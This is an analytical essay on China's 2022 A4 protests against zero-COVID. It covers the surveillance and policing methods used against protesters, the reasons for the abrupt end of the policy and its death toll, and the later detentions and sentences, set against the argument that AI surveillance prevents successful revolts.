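# China's A4 protests of 2022, the end of zero-COVID, and what they show about surveillance and revolt

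## How the protests arose under heavy surveillance, to 28 November 2022

Some writers on AI and politics argue that AI surveillance makes mass nonviolent revolt against autocracies far less likely to succeed. They reason that a government able to recognise faces, track phones and search messages by machine can find the organisers before a crowd forms and punish everyone who joins one. This argument is referred to below as the surveillance claim.

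China's A4 protests are a difficult case for the claim that surveillance prevents revolts from succeeding. In late November 2022, after a fire killed at least ten people in a locked-down district of Urumqi, in China's far west, people in dozens of cities protested against zero-COVID, the policy of ending every outbreak by mass testing, quarantine and lockdown. Many held up blank sheets of A4 paper, so the protests became known as the A4 or white paper protests. They took place under the most extensive surveillance system in the world, and within two weeks the government had dropped most of the policy. Wasserstrom and Yang, in *A Year of Protests, Ceremonies, and Surprises*, remark that outsiders easily assume China has no room left for dissent, and that this has never been true. But a protest isn't necessarily a revolt, so whether these protests contradict the claim depends largely on what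 the police could do in 2022 and what the protesters wanted.

### The surveillance system in 2022

Cameras get the most attention among China's surveillance tools. The figure usually cited for them is a forecast from December 2019, when the market-research firm IHS Markit expected the world to have a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, a little over half of them in China. Some of these feed face-recognition software, which compares faces with photographs on file. Phones give police a second way to find people, since a phone that is switched on reveals its rough position to the network. The political scientist Minxin Pei told the journalist Rachel Cheung in a 2024 interview, *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that if a person travels from Beijing to Shanghai, the Shanghai police know where they are as soon as they turn on their phone.

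During the pandemic, the authorities added the health code, a phone app that rated each person green, yellow or red according to test results, travel and contacts. Guards at stations, shops and housing compounds checked the colour before letting anyone in, so a red code could stop a person from travelling without police having to approach them.

Pei thinks the technology matters less than the people. A mask or a hat makes a face very hard to recognise, he told Cheung, and the cameras need constant cleaning because China is dusty. The human network is harder to avoid. Local governments divide their territory into grids of roughly 1,000 people, or 300 households, and assign each one a warden who patrols it and reports problems through an app. Pei estimates that there are also as many as 15 million informants. The largest group of informants reports mostly on the general mood and brewing trouble,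 and only about 3% of its reports concern dissidents or members of banned religious groups. Separately, the police run their own spies, about 40% of whom watch places such as libraries, railway stations and shopping malls.

Police also keep watch lists of people they regard as likely threats and monitor individually. Pei estimates that these lists cover between 0.76% and 0.91% of the population, or roughly 11 to 13 million people. All this surveillance is meant to achieve what Pei calls preventive repression, which is stopping opposition before it becomes public rather than punishing it afterwards. In his account, the Communist Party came to prefer this approach after 1989, when killing many people to crush the Tiananmen protests badly damaged its reputation.

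An episode in Henan province five months before the A4 protests shows preventive repression working. Several rural banks there had frozen customers' savings. In June 2022 some depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money, and others only planned to. Depositors in both groups found that their health codes had turned red, although they had no known contact with the virus. With a red code they could not board a train or check into a hotel, and they risked quarantine. The city's disciplinary office later admitted that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five of those officials.

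This was a near-perfect use of the system, because officials knew who the depositors were and roughly where they were going, and could stop them one at a time with little effort. Even so, it only delayed the depositors. *Grassroots Protests Are Frequent in Xi Jinping’s China*, from the American democracy organisation Freedom House, lists 16 protests by them from June onwards, including a large one in July. The trick also became a national scandal. One contributor to ChinaFile's *China in Protest*, a collection of scholars' first reactions to the November events, names it among the abuses that likely eroded public trust in the state.

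### The build-up

The Henan depositors were a small group with a private grievance, but zero-COVID gave one to almost everyone. More than 400 million people went through lockdowns in the first half of 2022, according to *Three Autumn Revolts* (Zuoyue 2023), an essay by a pseudonymous Chinese labour activist. On 18 September, a bus taking people to quarantine at night overturned in Guizhou province, killing 27 of them. Local governments had usually blamed such deaths on low-level staff who applied the rules too rigidly. In *What Were the True Demands of the “Blank Paper” Protests?*, a Duke University master's thesis, Wan (2025) argues that blaming staff did not work this time because the policy itself had put the passengers on the road.

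On 13 October, three days before the Communist Party congress that would give Xi Jinping a third term as leader, a man dressed as a construction worker hung two banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing and burned tyres to draw attention to them. Activists soon identified him as Peng Lifa. He asked for food instead of COVID tests, freedom instead of lockdowns and votes instead of a leader on one banner, and called for strikes and Xi's removal on the other. Police arrested him quickly, and censors even blocked searches for the word "bridge". No crowd gathered, but people wrote his slogans on the walls of public toilets and sent them to strangers on the underground by AirDrop, Apple's feature for passing files directly between nearby devices. Apple restricted AirDrop in China the following month. Freedom House later found at least 12 protests in China that reused Peng's language.

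Police had the capital under especially tight guard that week, and Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2023), a database of protests, records fewer protests nationwide around the congress. So the controls were working fairly well, yet one man still managed to protest. Protests increased after the congress. The database records 48 against COVID rules in September and October combined, and 89 in November alone.

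The roughest of these were workers' protests. On 14 November as many as a thousand migrant workers protested in Kangle Village, a crowded district of Guangzhou, according to Zuoyue; migrants in such places had been tearing down quarantine fences for months. In Zhengzhou, Foxconn was confining workers at its iPhone plant to a "closed loop" of factory and dormitory. In late October hundreds of them climbed the fences and set off home on foot, some walking 40 kilometres. On 22 and 23 November newly hired workers, furious over delayed bonuses, fought the police at the plant. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, describes workers smashing surveillance cameras and police using clubs, tear gas and a water cannon.

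Writers disagree about how much the Foxconn workers inspired the A4 protesters. Zuoyue gives them a large part, since videos of the fighting spread very fast on Chinese platforms. The editors of Chuang, the left-wing journal that translated Zuoyue's essay, doubt this because none of the participants whose accounts they had heard or read brought up Foxconn as a motive, and those they asked directly ranked it no higher than countless other lockdown disasters. These accounts are informal evidence, but they are more direct than Zuoyue's. The editors also point out that the November riot was mainly about pay.

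Disappointment was probably the immediate provocation for students and office workers. On 11 November the government relaxed the rules slightly in its Twenty Measures, but several cities then locked down again as cases rose. A contributor to ChinaFile thinks this reversal may have exhausted people's patience. In the same week, Chinese viewers could watch tens of thousands of unmasked football fans at the World Cup in Qatar.

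### The Urumqi fire

On the evening of 24 November a fire broke out on the fifteenth floor of an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where residents had lived under some form of lockdown for more than three months. The fire burned for almost three hours, and officials traced it to a faulty power strip. The official toll is ten dead and nine injured, and all of the dead were Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people native to the region. The *Uyghur Times*, an exile outlet, put the number of deaths at 44 after interviewing residents and neighbours. Nobody outside the government has been able to establish the true number.

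Accounts differ on whether the lockdown contributed to these deaths. Videos showed fire engines stuck at a distance, their water barely reaching the building, and the local fire captain said he had to remove bollards to get closer. An electrician who worked at the compound attributed the obstruction to ordinary traffic barriers that had nothing to do with COVID. But Thornton (2023), in *The A4 Movement*, writes that the parked cars of quarantined residents were part of the obstruction. If that is right, the lockdown slowed the engines even if the bollards were unrelated to it.

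There is good evidence of blocked access, but weaker evidence that the exits were sealed. Thornton, a political scientist at Oxford, states as fact that someone had welded them shut from outside, while Wan reports only that residents' videos showed locked doors. Officials denied sealing the building and said residents could go out because the area was "low risk".

At a press conference the day after the fire, an official blamed the victims for their poor ability to rescue themselves. People all over China who had also spent weeks behind barriers heard him. A student at a law university in Xi'an made a placard that described the year's disasters (the bus crash, the refused hospital treatment, the fire) as if the writer had suffered each one, and ended "I will be next".

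### 25 to 28 November

The first marches were in Urumqi on 25 November. Crowds walked through several districts demanding an end to the lockdown. Some carried national flags and sang the national anthem and *The Internationale*, a socialist hymn. Most of the marchers were Han Chinese, the country's majority, although the dead were Uyghurs. Officials came out to calm the crowds, and the local party secretary promised to lift the strictest measures in low-risk areas.

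Staff at the Communication University of China's Nanjing campus reportedly took down posters commemorating the victims, and a student stood on the steps holding a blank sheet of A4 paper. A man snatched it from her, but she stayed there with her arms raised as if still holding it. Wan dates this to about 4 p.m. on 26 November, though Thornton seems to date it a day earlier. Hundreds of students joined her with blank sheets and phone torches, and the video spread widely.

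That night people in Shanghai gathered with candles and flowers on Middle Urumqi Road, which they chose for its name. The vigil turned into a protest against zero-COVID, and then part of the crowd shouted for Xi Jinping and the Communist Party to step down. In the early hours police surrounded the crowd, used pepper spray and made arrests, but people came back the next night.

In Beijing, students at the Central Academy of Fine Arts had held a vigil as early as the 25th, according to Thornton. By Sunday the 27th, people were protesting at several places across the city. Students at Tsinghua University held up an equation by the physicist Alexander Friedmann, whose name sounds like "free man". In the evening hundreds of people, many of them women in their twenties and thirties, marched with candles near Liangma Bridge and called for an end to lockdowns and for freedom, including freedom of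 the press. When police warned them not to call for an end to lockdowns and testing, the marchers started chanting for more of both.

Over these days police broke up some gatherings by force but let many others run for hours, which Pei attributes partly to the weekend. Kevin Slaten, who runs Freedom House's protest database, warned against reading this as tolerance. In Radio Free Asia's *China quells COVID protests but memories of mass mobilization will be harder* he describes "immediate repression", beatings and universities sending students home early. By Monday the 28th police were out in large numbers at the weekend's main protest sites in Beijing and Shanghai. In Hangzhou they arrived at the site of a planned vigil before the mourners. A Chinese-language news report cited by Thornton says they kept a rectangle of about 50 by 70 metres clear in front of an Apple store, which the reporter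 thought looked like a giant sheet of white paper.

### The demands and the blank paper

"End the lockdown" was the most frequent slogan in the protests that Freedom House recorded. Calls for Xi to go were rare. International IDEA's *China* (2022), a monthly bulletin from an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, reports them in "some limited cases". They still got far more attention abroad than the lockdown slogan. That attention was partly justified, because nearly all protests since 1989 had kept to local demands and local officials, as one ChinaFile contributor notes.

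In a thesis, Wan sorted what protesters expressed in 226 incidents on 26 and 27 November into nine types. Wan took the incidents from the archive of Li Laoshi, a Twitter account run from abroad to which people in China sent videos and photographs. Of 397 expressions, only 13, or about 3%, clearly voiced discontent with the government as a whole. The largest group, 74, concerned restrictions on movement, and another 58 concerned freedom of speech.

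I would not rely too heavily on the 3% figure. It is a sound guide to what people dared to spell out but a poor one to what they thought, because 97 of the 397 expressions were blank paper, near-blank paper or vague appeals to freedom, and the people behind them may have wanted a new testing regime or a new government. The coding also gives a chant by hundreds of people in Shanghai no more weight than a poster on a wall.

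The paper was blank for much the same reason. Chinese police can charge almost anybody under Article 293 of the criminal code, "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", and Wan reads the empty sheet as a response to that law, because it gives a prosecutor no words to quote. Some protesters did something similar with text. They copied out Peng Lifa's "we don't want" and "we want" but left gaps where the nouns had been, and a note on a board at Shanghai Normal University read "This is blank paper". White is also the Chinese colour of mourning. A protester in Beijing told Reuters that the sheet stood for "everything we want to say but cannot say". Radio Free Asia's *Mute Protest* points out that people had already used blank sheets in the Soviet Union and Belarus, and in Hong Kong in 2020. The sheets failed as legal protection, since police still arrested people under Article 293.

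### The size of the protests

Counts of the protests differ by a factor of five, mostly because the counters used different material and counted different things. Nathan Ruser, an analyst at an Australian think tank, found 43 public protests in 22 cities between 26 and 28 November, as reported in Statista's *Protests Against 'Zero Covid' Policy Spread in China*. Freedom House counted 73 protests in the late-November movement, using news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. Wan found 69 entries for the 26th and 27th in the same database, four of them unrelated to the movement, and judged the Chinese platforms too heavily censored to give a fair sample. Wan's thesis counts 226 using the Li Laoshi archive, which escaped the censors. But the archive includes acts as small as pinning up a blank sheet, and it depends on who managed to send material abroad.

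Thornton instead measures how widely the protests spread, reporting at least 39 cities, 21 provinces and more than 200 university campuses. Her source for the number of cities is a *New York Times* article dated 26 November, before the weekend was over, so that figure is best treated as approximate. The campus figure fits Wan's data, in which more than half of the expressions come from universities.

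Reports from Nanjing, Shanghai, Beijing and Xi'an mostly describe modest crowds of hundreds, which were large for China but not unheard of. Between June and September 2022, according to Voice of America's report on the Freedom House data, 60% of protests drew 10 to 99 people, and 47 protests drew 100 to 999. November was unusual because so many crowds came out in the same few days over the same cause. Freedom House also found that lockdown protests were larger than other dissent and more likely to end in arrests. Across all 1,080 acts of dissent that it logged from June to early December, it had direct evidence of detentions or arrests in 92, or 8.5%.

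Nobody has a reliable total for the A4 protests. Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of the White Paper Protests* (2025) reports thousands of protesters in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Freedom House estimates at least 23,000 participants in all the protests it recorded over those six months, whatever their cause. Even if several times that many people protested in late November alone, they were well under one in ten thousand of China's 1.4 billion people.

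## Why zero-COVID ended, November 2022 to January 2023

The protesters were a tiny share of the population, yet within two weeks the government had granted their most common demand. Chinese officials had already been discussing a way out of zero-COVID for months before the fire in Urumqi, and by November they had strong reasons to want one. The evidence best fits a plan for a slow exit in 2023, which the protests helped turn into a sudden one in December 2022.

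### Plans for a gradual exit

In March 2022, health experts gave China's cabinet a report of over 100 pages on how to leave zero-COVID, according to *Ignoring experts, China's sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives* (Kang, 2023), an Associated Press investigation based on internal documents and more than 20 interviews. They proposed more vaccination, more intensive-care beds, stocks of antiviral drugs and a trial reopening on the island of Hainan. Then the virus spread in Shanghai, Xi locked the city down, and the discussion stopped. When scientists later petitioned the government to start preparing, officials told them to keep quiet until after the party congress.

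After the congress ended on 22 October, with Xi's third term secure, discussion of reopening resumed almost at once. Before the month was out, medical experts and senior officials held a closed meeting with Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group headed by Xi that takes China's main political decisions. Wang repeatedly asked how many people would die in the worst case and pressed the others to draw up plans for reopening at different speeds, according to *How China's new No.2 hastened the end of Xi's zero-COVID policy*, a Reuters investigation carried by Lincoln Daily News. In early November Sun Chunlan, the vice-premier in charge of the pandemic response, also consulted experts. Zhong Nanshan, a prominent doctor, presented data at her meetings from Hong Kong on the low death rate of Omicron, the highly infectious variant then spreading in China.

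On 4 November, three weeks before the protests, former chief epidemiologist Zeng Guang told an investors' conference that many new policies would arrive within five to six months, according to Reuters' *China to make 'substantial' COVID policy changes soon*. His statement agrees with a health official's account in the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, which says an earlier plan would have started the reopening after the national legislature's annual meeting in March 2023. Anonymous officials who talk after the event have a motive to claim that there was a plan all along, but Zeng spoke publicly before the protests.

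The government issued the Twenty Measures on 11 November, a day after the Standing Committee met. They cut quarantine by two days for close contacts and arriving travellers, redrew the risk zones and ended a rule that banned flights with too many infected passengers. The committee still promised to keep zero-COVID, and Bloomberg's *China's new political elite are sticking with their 'COVID Zero' restrictions* (2022) describes the change as an instruction to be more targeted. But Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, notices a shift in tone. The party publicised only three of the committee's meetings in 2022. At the first two, in March and May, Xi threatened officials who lost control of the virus and demanded a struggle against anyone who questioned the policy. At the third, in November, he also asked officials to limit the damage to society and the economy.

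### Infections and money

Infections were spreading too quickly for China's leaders to end zero-COVID slowly. The figures below come from the National Health Commission's daily bulletins *Oct 29* (2022) and *Nov 28* (2022).

| | 28 October | 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| New confirmed cases | 377 | 3,822 |
| New asymptomatic infections | 1,281 | 36,525 |
| Total new infections | 1,658 | 40,347 |
| Close contacts under medical observation | 510,202 | 1,851,120 |

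The total for 27 November was the fifth daily record in a row (The Jakarta Post, 2022). Pei uses official case numbers to show that zero-COVID was failing, but China counted infections without symptoms separately. His weekly averages pass 4,000 a day only at the end of November, which fits confirmed cases alone, so he left out about nine infections in ten. This makes his argument look weaker than it is, since confirmed cases grew tenfold that month and total infections grew about 24-fold. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because Pei suspects that around the congress either local authorities tightened controls or the National Health Commission did not report the true number of infections. Even so, with 1.85 million contacts under observation, a policy that depended on isolating every contact was plainly in trouble.

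The World Health Organization said in December that the virus had been spreading "intensively" before the government lifted its controls, because the controls were no longer stopping it. If so, the protests did not start the winter wave, although lifting the controls after the protests sped it up.

Pei gives even more weight to the economy and public finances. The economy grew by 4.8% in the first quarter of 2022 and hardly at all in the second, when Omicron lockdowns spread. A monthly survey of manufacturers by the business publication Caixin showed activity shrinking for four straight months before zero-COVID ended. From January to August local governments took in 7.4 trillion yuan and spent 14.4 trillion, and the funds that include their land sales fell by nearly 27%. In 21 provinces revenue grew before March and fell afterwards. By November many local governments had stopped offering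 free tests, according to ChinaFile's *The Beginning of the End for Zero-COVID?*.

Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Land sales fell largely because of a property slump that had its own causes. Local governments always spend far more than they collect, and after Pei adjusts for tax rebates, their revenue rose by 4.5% over those eight months, though spending rose faster. Assuming that health spending would otherwise have grown like other budgets, he estimates the direct cost of zero-COVID in 2022 at 229 billion yuan ($33 billion), less than 1% of the year's public spending. The lost output was probably a much bigger burden than the tests.

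Business leaders also complained. Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, warned the leadership in a letter that China could lose its place as the "factory of the world" if zero-COVID continued. Thornton places the letter before the Twenty Measures, so it may have contributed to that first relaxation. But none of these pressures explains why the policy collapsed in the first week of December. The economic pressures had been building since spring.

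### From the Twenty Measures to the Ten Measures

The gradual exit went wrong immediately. Local officials had good reason to distrust a milder rule, since by May their superiors had dismissed, demoted or otherwise disciplined more than 4,000 of them over outbreaks. Shijiazhuang, a city near Beijing, cancelled mass testing and then brought back harsh controls within days. A person familiar with the matter told Kang that Xi called the city's officials to ask for measures that were neither too strict nor too soft. Many residents also feared the virus. Thornton writes that daily trips on public transport in Chongqing fell from 2.75 million to 61,000 after the authorities announced a relaxation. Several cities locked down again, and on 22 November the cabinet's pandemic task force still promised that zero-COVID would not change.

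Officials began to retreat within a day of the weekend protests. On Monday 28 November, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'A new situation'*, a Beijing official forbade blocking fire exits and the entrances to housing compounds with hard fences. Two days later Sun Chunlan spoke of a "new situation" and "new tasks" in fighting the pandemic. The state news agency Xinhua reported her meeting in about 160 words late in the evening, and Frontline, an Indian magazine, treats that report as the turning point. In private, Sun told medical experts that the state planned to "walk briskly" out of zero-COVID, and one of them thought the leadership had become more radical than the experts.

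On 1 December Xi discussed the unrest with Charles Michel, the president of the European Council. Xi said that people were frustrated after three years of COVID and that the protesters were "mainly students, or teenagers in university". According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, he also said that the strictest rules could go because Omicron was less virulent. He therefore gave both a political and a medical reason. The public learned of his remarks through European officials, and Huang cautions in *Did China's Street Protests End Harsh COVID Policies?* that it is unclear whether Xi used the word "protest".

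Outsiders still expected the exit to take months. On 2 December the Press Herald (2022) quoted a health-policy specialist in Shanghai who thought China should be ready to overhaul the policy in the first half of 2023. It also reported that officials aimed to get 90% of people over 80 up to date with their vaccinations by late January. The government would probably not have set that deadline if it had long intended to reopen in early December.

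On 7 December the health authorities issued the Ten Measures, which ended most testing requirements, compulsory central quarantine and most uses of the health code, and let people with mild infections isolate at home. On 8 January 2023 the government downgraded COVID from a Class A to a Class B infectious disease, which ended what remained of zero-COVID.

### Pei's case for 27 November

No official source has said when Xi decided to end zero-COVID. Pei thinks Xi made the decision at an unannounced emergency meeting of the Standing Committee on Sunday 27 November, while people were still on the streets. He starts from the party's usual practice of answering protests with both concessions and coercion, and offers three clues.

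On 28 November Chen Wenqing, the new head of domestic security, convened the party commission that oversees the police and courts. He ordered a crackdown on "hostile forces" and referred to recent decisions by the party's central leadership. Pei infers that the Standing Committee had given Chen his orders the day before. That is plausible for policing, but Chen's remarks contain no information about COVID policy. Xinhua also said in its headline that the meeting was about carrying out the spirit of the party congress, so the "decisions" may have been made before 27 November.

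A press notice from Lin'an, a district of Hangzhou, deals more directly with COVID. It describes a 2 December meeting where local party leaders studied a recent Standing Committee meeting and Xi's instructions on the pandemic. The notice repeats Sun's phrase about a new situation and doesn't mention zero-COVID. The only recent Standing Committee meeting that had been publicised, on 10 November, reaffirmed the policy, so Pei concludes that there must have been a later one. He may well be right, but the notice doesn't date the Standing Committee meeting. Lin'an officials could also have been studying the November meeting late and using language Sun had introduced two days earlier.

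The best evidence for the date is a pair of front-page commentaries in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*. Both used the pen name Zhong Yin, which sounds like "voice of the Centre" and which the paper keeps for authoritative messages. The commentary on 27 November promised to maintain zero-COVID "unswervingly", but the next day's was softer in tone and did not mention it. Someone senior evidently changed the line overnight, though they may only have wanted to avoid provoking the crowds with a hated slogan while the leaders worked out what to do.

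Together the clues make a meeting that weekend likely, but they are much weaker evidence that the leaders decided there on a complete exit. Kang mentions no such meeting and reports that Xi told officials to change the controls on 6 December, with little direct input from health experts on the final decision. The leaders could have agreed on 27 November to loosen the policy, then decided over the following week how far to go.

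### How much the protests contributed

Freedom House calls the end of zero-COVID the most consequential concession that Chinese protesters have won in the period it has monitored. Its researchers logged 216 protests against the policy in 2022, peaking about a week before the policy ended. We can't tell from this timing whether the protests ended the policy, because infections were setting records in the same week.

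Better evidence comes from three current and former state employees, who told Kang that many people in the government believe the protests hastened Xi's decision. One of them called the protests "the trigger". Reuters heard that top leaders chose a hurried reopening because they thought the dissenters were a greater political risk than an unchecked virus, according to a summary of its investigation on the site 6do.world. These sources are anonymous, and few people can know what Xi thought. But their account fits the public record: officials defended zero-COVID through weeks of rising infections, then stopped using the phrase within a day or two of the protests.

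Pei and Thornton both conclude that the protests affected the timing of the exit from zero-COVID but were not its main cause. Pei calls them a "marginal, albeit real" reason because, he argues, the party could have crushed them quickly. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that they made the government replace a gradual exit with a "big bang". A cause that shortens a process from months to ten days is hardly marginal, even if the process would have begun without it.

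Brian Wong, a political theorist, argues in The Diplomat's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* that the protests at most amplified a change that began in early November. He attributes its speed to senior officials, who had to overstate the new line to be believed after years of strict orders, and to local officials, who then competed to comply. Zhuoran Li, whose argument appears in ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID*, thinks Beijing ended the policy by accident, because its directives were vague enough for local officials to read them as permission to stop. Both accounts help explain why controls ended so fast once they began to ease, but not why Sun was privately promising a quick exit days after the protests, or why the central government then issued the Ten Measures.

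A more cynical reading is that the protests were useful to Xi. Taisu Zhang, a law professor at Yale whom Huang cites, suggests that they gave the government a "political off-ramp" because leaders could say the public had asked for the reopening if many people died after it. Kawashima Shin makes much the same argument in The Diplomat. Some people on Chinese social media did blame the protesters for the deaths. But the government made little use of the excuse at home, which is hard to explain if Xi wanted the protests as cover. State media credited the party's foresight, and a leaked directive told them to rebut the claim that China had been "forced to open".

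If the plans to reopen in March 2023 were real, the protests brought the reopening forward by about three months at most. The true figure may be smaller, since infections were growing so fast that the government might soon have had to choose between far harsher lockdowns and abandoning zero-COVID.

Smaller concessions support the same conclusion. Freedom House found some concession in 51 of the 1,080 acts of dissent in its 2022 data, or just under 5%, and found them more often after anti-lockdown protests than after others. Its broad definition includes officials merely acknowledging a grievance, and a concession that follows a protest may have other causes. Lockdown protesters were also easier to satisfy than, say, unpaid workers, because a local official could often just open a gate.

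### The cost of the sudden exit

The government reopened at the start of winter, when respiratory viruses spread most easily. Many old people were missing vaccine doses, and pharmacies were short of medicine. China's disease control centre later estimated that about 80% of the population caught the virus within six weeks. Officials reported 59,938 COVID-related deaths between 8 December and 12 January, compared with 5,272 in the previous three years, according to The Diplomat (2023). The 59,938 figure includes only deaths in hospital.

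Independent estimates are far higher than the official figure. Fung, Liang and colleagues, in *Excess Mortality in Mainland China after the End of the Zero COVID Policy*, reviewed research on excess deaths, those beyond the number expected in normal times. They found four national estimates, ranging from 0.71 million to 1.87 million, or roughly 12 to 31 times the official figure. Researchers had no access to death registers, so they used obituaries, internet searches for death-related words, and a survey of families. Fung and colleagues rated all four studies at high risk of bias.

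*Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China's Zero-COVID Exit*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarizes another study, by Guojun He, Shuo Li and Yucheng Quan. They followed 10,705 prominent people over 65, including legislators and leading scientists, whose deaths institutions announce publicly. Deaths in this group stayed near normal for two weeks after the reopening, then peaked at the end of December at more than ten times the usual weekly number. Applying the group's death rates by age and sex to the whole country gives at least 1.44 million excess deaths among people over 65, and perhaps as many as 2.56 million. The lower figure assumes that ordinary people were at least as likely to die as the elite, which seems safe given the elite's better medical care. The total was therefore probably a million or more, though the exact number is unknown.

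Many of these people would have died in any reopening. Kang cites modelling by the University of Hong Kong and estimates by scientists that better vaccination and stocks of antivirals could have prevented 200,000 to 300,000 deaths. The protests may have left the government less time for these preparations, but it had already failed to use the experts' plan for eight months. It also refused to approve foreign mRNA vaccines, both before and after it ended zero-COVID. A former official at the disease control centre told Kang that even three days' notice would have been good.

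## How participants were traced and punished, 2022 to 2026

While officials were dismantling zero-COVID, police were tracing the people who had protested against it, often within a day or two of the protests. Most received only a warning. A smaller number spent weeks or months in detention and, as far as anyone outside the government can tell, only a handful went to prison.

### How police found the protesters

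According to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, a man in his twenties named Zhang wore a balaclava and goggles to the Beijing protest of 27 November. When he thought plainclothes officers were following him, he hid in some bushes and changed his jacket. He got home safely, but the next day police phoned and told him they had detected his phone near the protest. Twenty minutes later three officers knocked at his door, although he hadn't told them where he lived.

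Zhang had disguised his face but carried his phone. Chinese phone companies must check a customer's identity before providing a number, so a list of the phones in an area is nearly a list of names. Reporters describe several ways of getting such a list. The Times mentions small boxes that imitate a phone mast and record every phone that passes. NPR's *China's authorities are quietly rounding up people who protested against COVID rules* refers to data from phone towers. In *Yashar Shohret*, a magazine feature about a Uyghur singer who joined the protests, Xiao Li (2023) writes that Beijing police collected numbers with "signal trucks" and then called people one by one. Police have to put a fake mast in place before or during a protest, but they can consult a phone company's records afterwards, and they may well have done both.

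Another Beijing protester, Wang, wore no hat or sunglasses and took off his medical mask at one point. Two days later an officer phoned, told him that face recognition had identified him and warned that there would be no second chance. Journalists from the news agency AFP also saw officers filming the Beijing crowd with handheld cameras, and Xiao Li said police went directly to the homes of people who appeared in videos on foreign websites. The Times also lists informants among the methods but describes no case in which one identified a protester.

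Nearly all of this rests on what police told the people they had caught. Officers have good reason to exaggerate their technology, because doing so makes resistance seem pointless, and to keep quiet about informants. They could easily have found Wang through his phone and told him they had recognised his face. The evidence for phone tracking is better, because police also called people who had not protested. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who gave protesters free advice, told AFP that many of the people who called her from Beijing had "genuinely just walked past". An informant would have little reason to report passers-by, but a search of all the phones in the area would pick them up automatically. The lawyer could only guess at the details, and thought the data might have come from scanners at the site or from the health codes that people scanned when they took taxis there.

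Police could use the protesters they had found to trace others. In Shanghai, they confiscated the phone of every person Wang Shengsheng knew had been summoned for questioning. In Beijing, friends of some detainees saw the detainees' accounts on Telegram, an encrypted messaging app, become active during their detention.

An unnamed source in Radio Free Asia's *Dozens of young people detained over November’s 'white paper' protests* claims that police detained at least 40 people after breaking into the phones and iPads of two women, Cao Zhixin and Yang Liu. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the timing fits, since police took Cao's phone on 29 November and began their main round of arrests in Beijing three weeks later. The detainees' connections to one another also suggest that police worked through personal contacts. A list compiled by the advocacy group Chinese Human Rights Defenders,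 in Radio Free Asia's *People detained in China for ‘white paper’ protests*, includes Yang's boyfriend, another detainee's roommate, and someone who had not protested but had helped people in custody.

### From warning calls to formal arrest

Many people received only a phone call or a visit from police, who usually made them promise not to protest again. Police took others in for questioning. Wang Shengsheng received more than 20 calls from protesters or their friends and relatives, and most of the detentions she heard about lasted less than a day. In Shanghai, police took busloads of protesters to police stations on the night of 27 November, screened them and released most of them.

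Criminal detention is more serious. Chinese law lets police hold a suspect for up to 37 days before prosecutors must approve a formal arrest, which usually leads to a trial. Police can also release the suspect on bail for up to a year while the case stays open. Xiao Li writes that police in Chengdu, in the south-west, acted fastest. They detained the most conspicuous people in the crowd on the night of the protest and released most of them on bail after 21 days. Beijing police were less decisive, taking some protesters for blood tests, the last step before a detention centre, and then suddenly receiving orders to release them.

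The case of Cao Zhixin and her friends shows how a protester could move up this scale. Cao was a 26-year-old editor at Peking University Press with no history of activism. According to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Cao Zhixin (曹芷馨)* (2023), she asked in a group chat before the Beijing vigil whether there was any legal risk. She and her friends brought flowers and poems. Two days later police held them for about 24 hours and confiscated their phones, and she assumed the matter was over.

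On 18 December, eleven days after the Ten Measures had ended most of zero-COVID, police started detaining Cao's friends again. She learned that officers were making them sign detention notices that left the crime and the place of detention blank. She went home to her family in Hunan province and recorded a video for friends to publish if she disappeared. Police from Beijing took her on 23 December, and her friends published the video on 16 January. Freedom House's *Chinese Authorities Must Release “Blank Paper” Protesters* (2023), a joint statement by 25 organisations, gives 19 January as the date of formal arrest for Cao, the writer Li Siqi, the accountant Li Yuanjing and the teacher Zhai Dengrui. The charge against all four was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which carries up to five years in prison, or ten in serious cases.

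Police released the four women in April 2023. An activist quoted in The Diplomat said they were released on bail. By then Cao had lost her job and her rented room, and police still had her phone, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders and McCarthy and Gan's CNN report, *Chinese zero-Covid protesters released after four months in custody*. The human rights lawyer Teng Biao told CNN that cases like theirs usually lapse in practice. That seems to have happened here. Sophie Richardson of Chinese Human Rights Defenders did not name any of the four when she called for the release of jailed protesters in *China's 'White Paper' Protests* in November 2025.

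It is unclear why police chose these women out of the hundreds at the river. A friend of one of them told NPR that police were "trying to find an organizer to blame". Officers asked a journalist in the group about feminist organisations. Because an accountant ran a Telegram group about the vigil, they decided that she had organised it. They also accused a woman who said she had only been drinking at a riverside bar, and whom the German magazine *Der Spiegel* then put on its cover holding a blank sheet. Xiao Li thinks that some detainees were just easy to catch and helped officers meet their quotas. The vigil may not have had an organiser. Surveillance was good at finding people who had been present, but there is little sign that it helped police understand how the vigil came about.

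### Prison sentences

The table shows the five best-known prison cases connected with the A4 protests or with Peng Lifa's protest on Sitong Bridge that October.

| Person | Reason for the sentence | Sentence | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamile Wayit | Video about the A4 protests | 3 years | Released 28 December 2025 |
| Chen Pinlin | Documentary about the A4 protests | 3½ years | In prison, probably until May 2027 |
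| Yashar Shohret | Uyghur songs and books | 3 years | Released 10 August 2026 |
| Zeng Yuxuan | Planned Tiananmen commemoration in Hong Kong | 6 months | Missing since 12 October 2023 |
| Peng Lifa | Banners on Sitong Bridge | 9 years (unconfirmed) | In an unknown prison |

None of the five went to prison simply for joining the A4 protests. Kamile Wayit and Chen Pinlin were punished most directly over the protests, both for publishing material about them.

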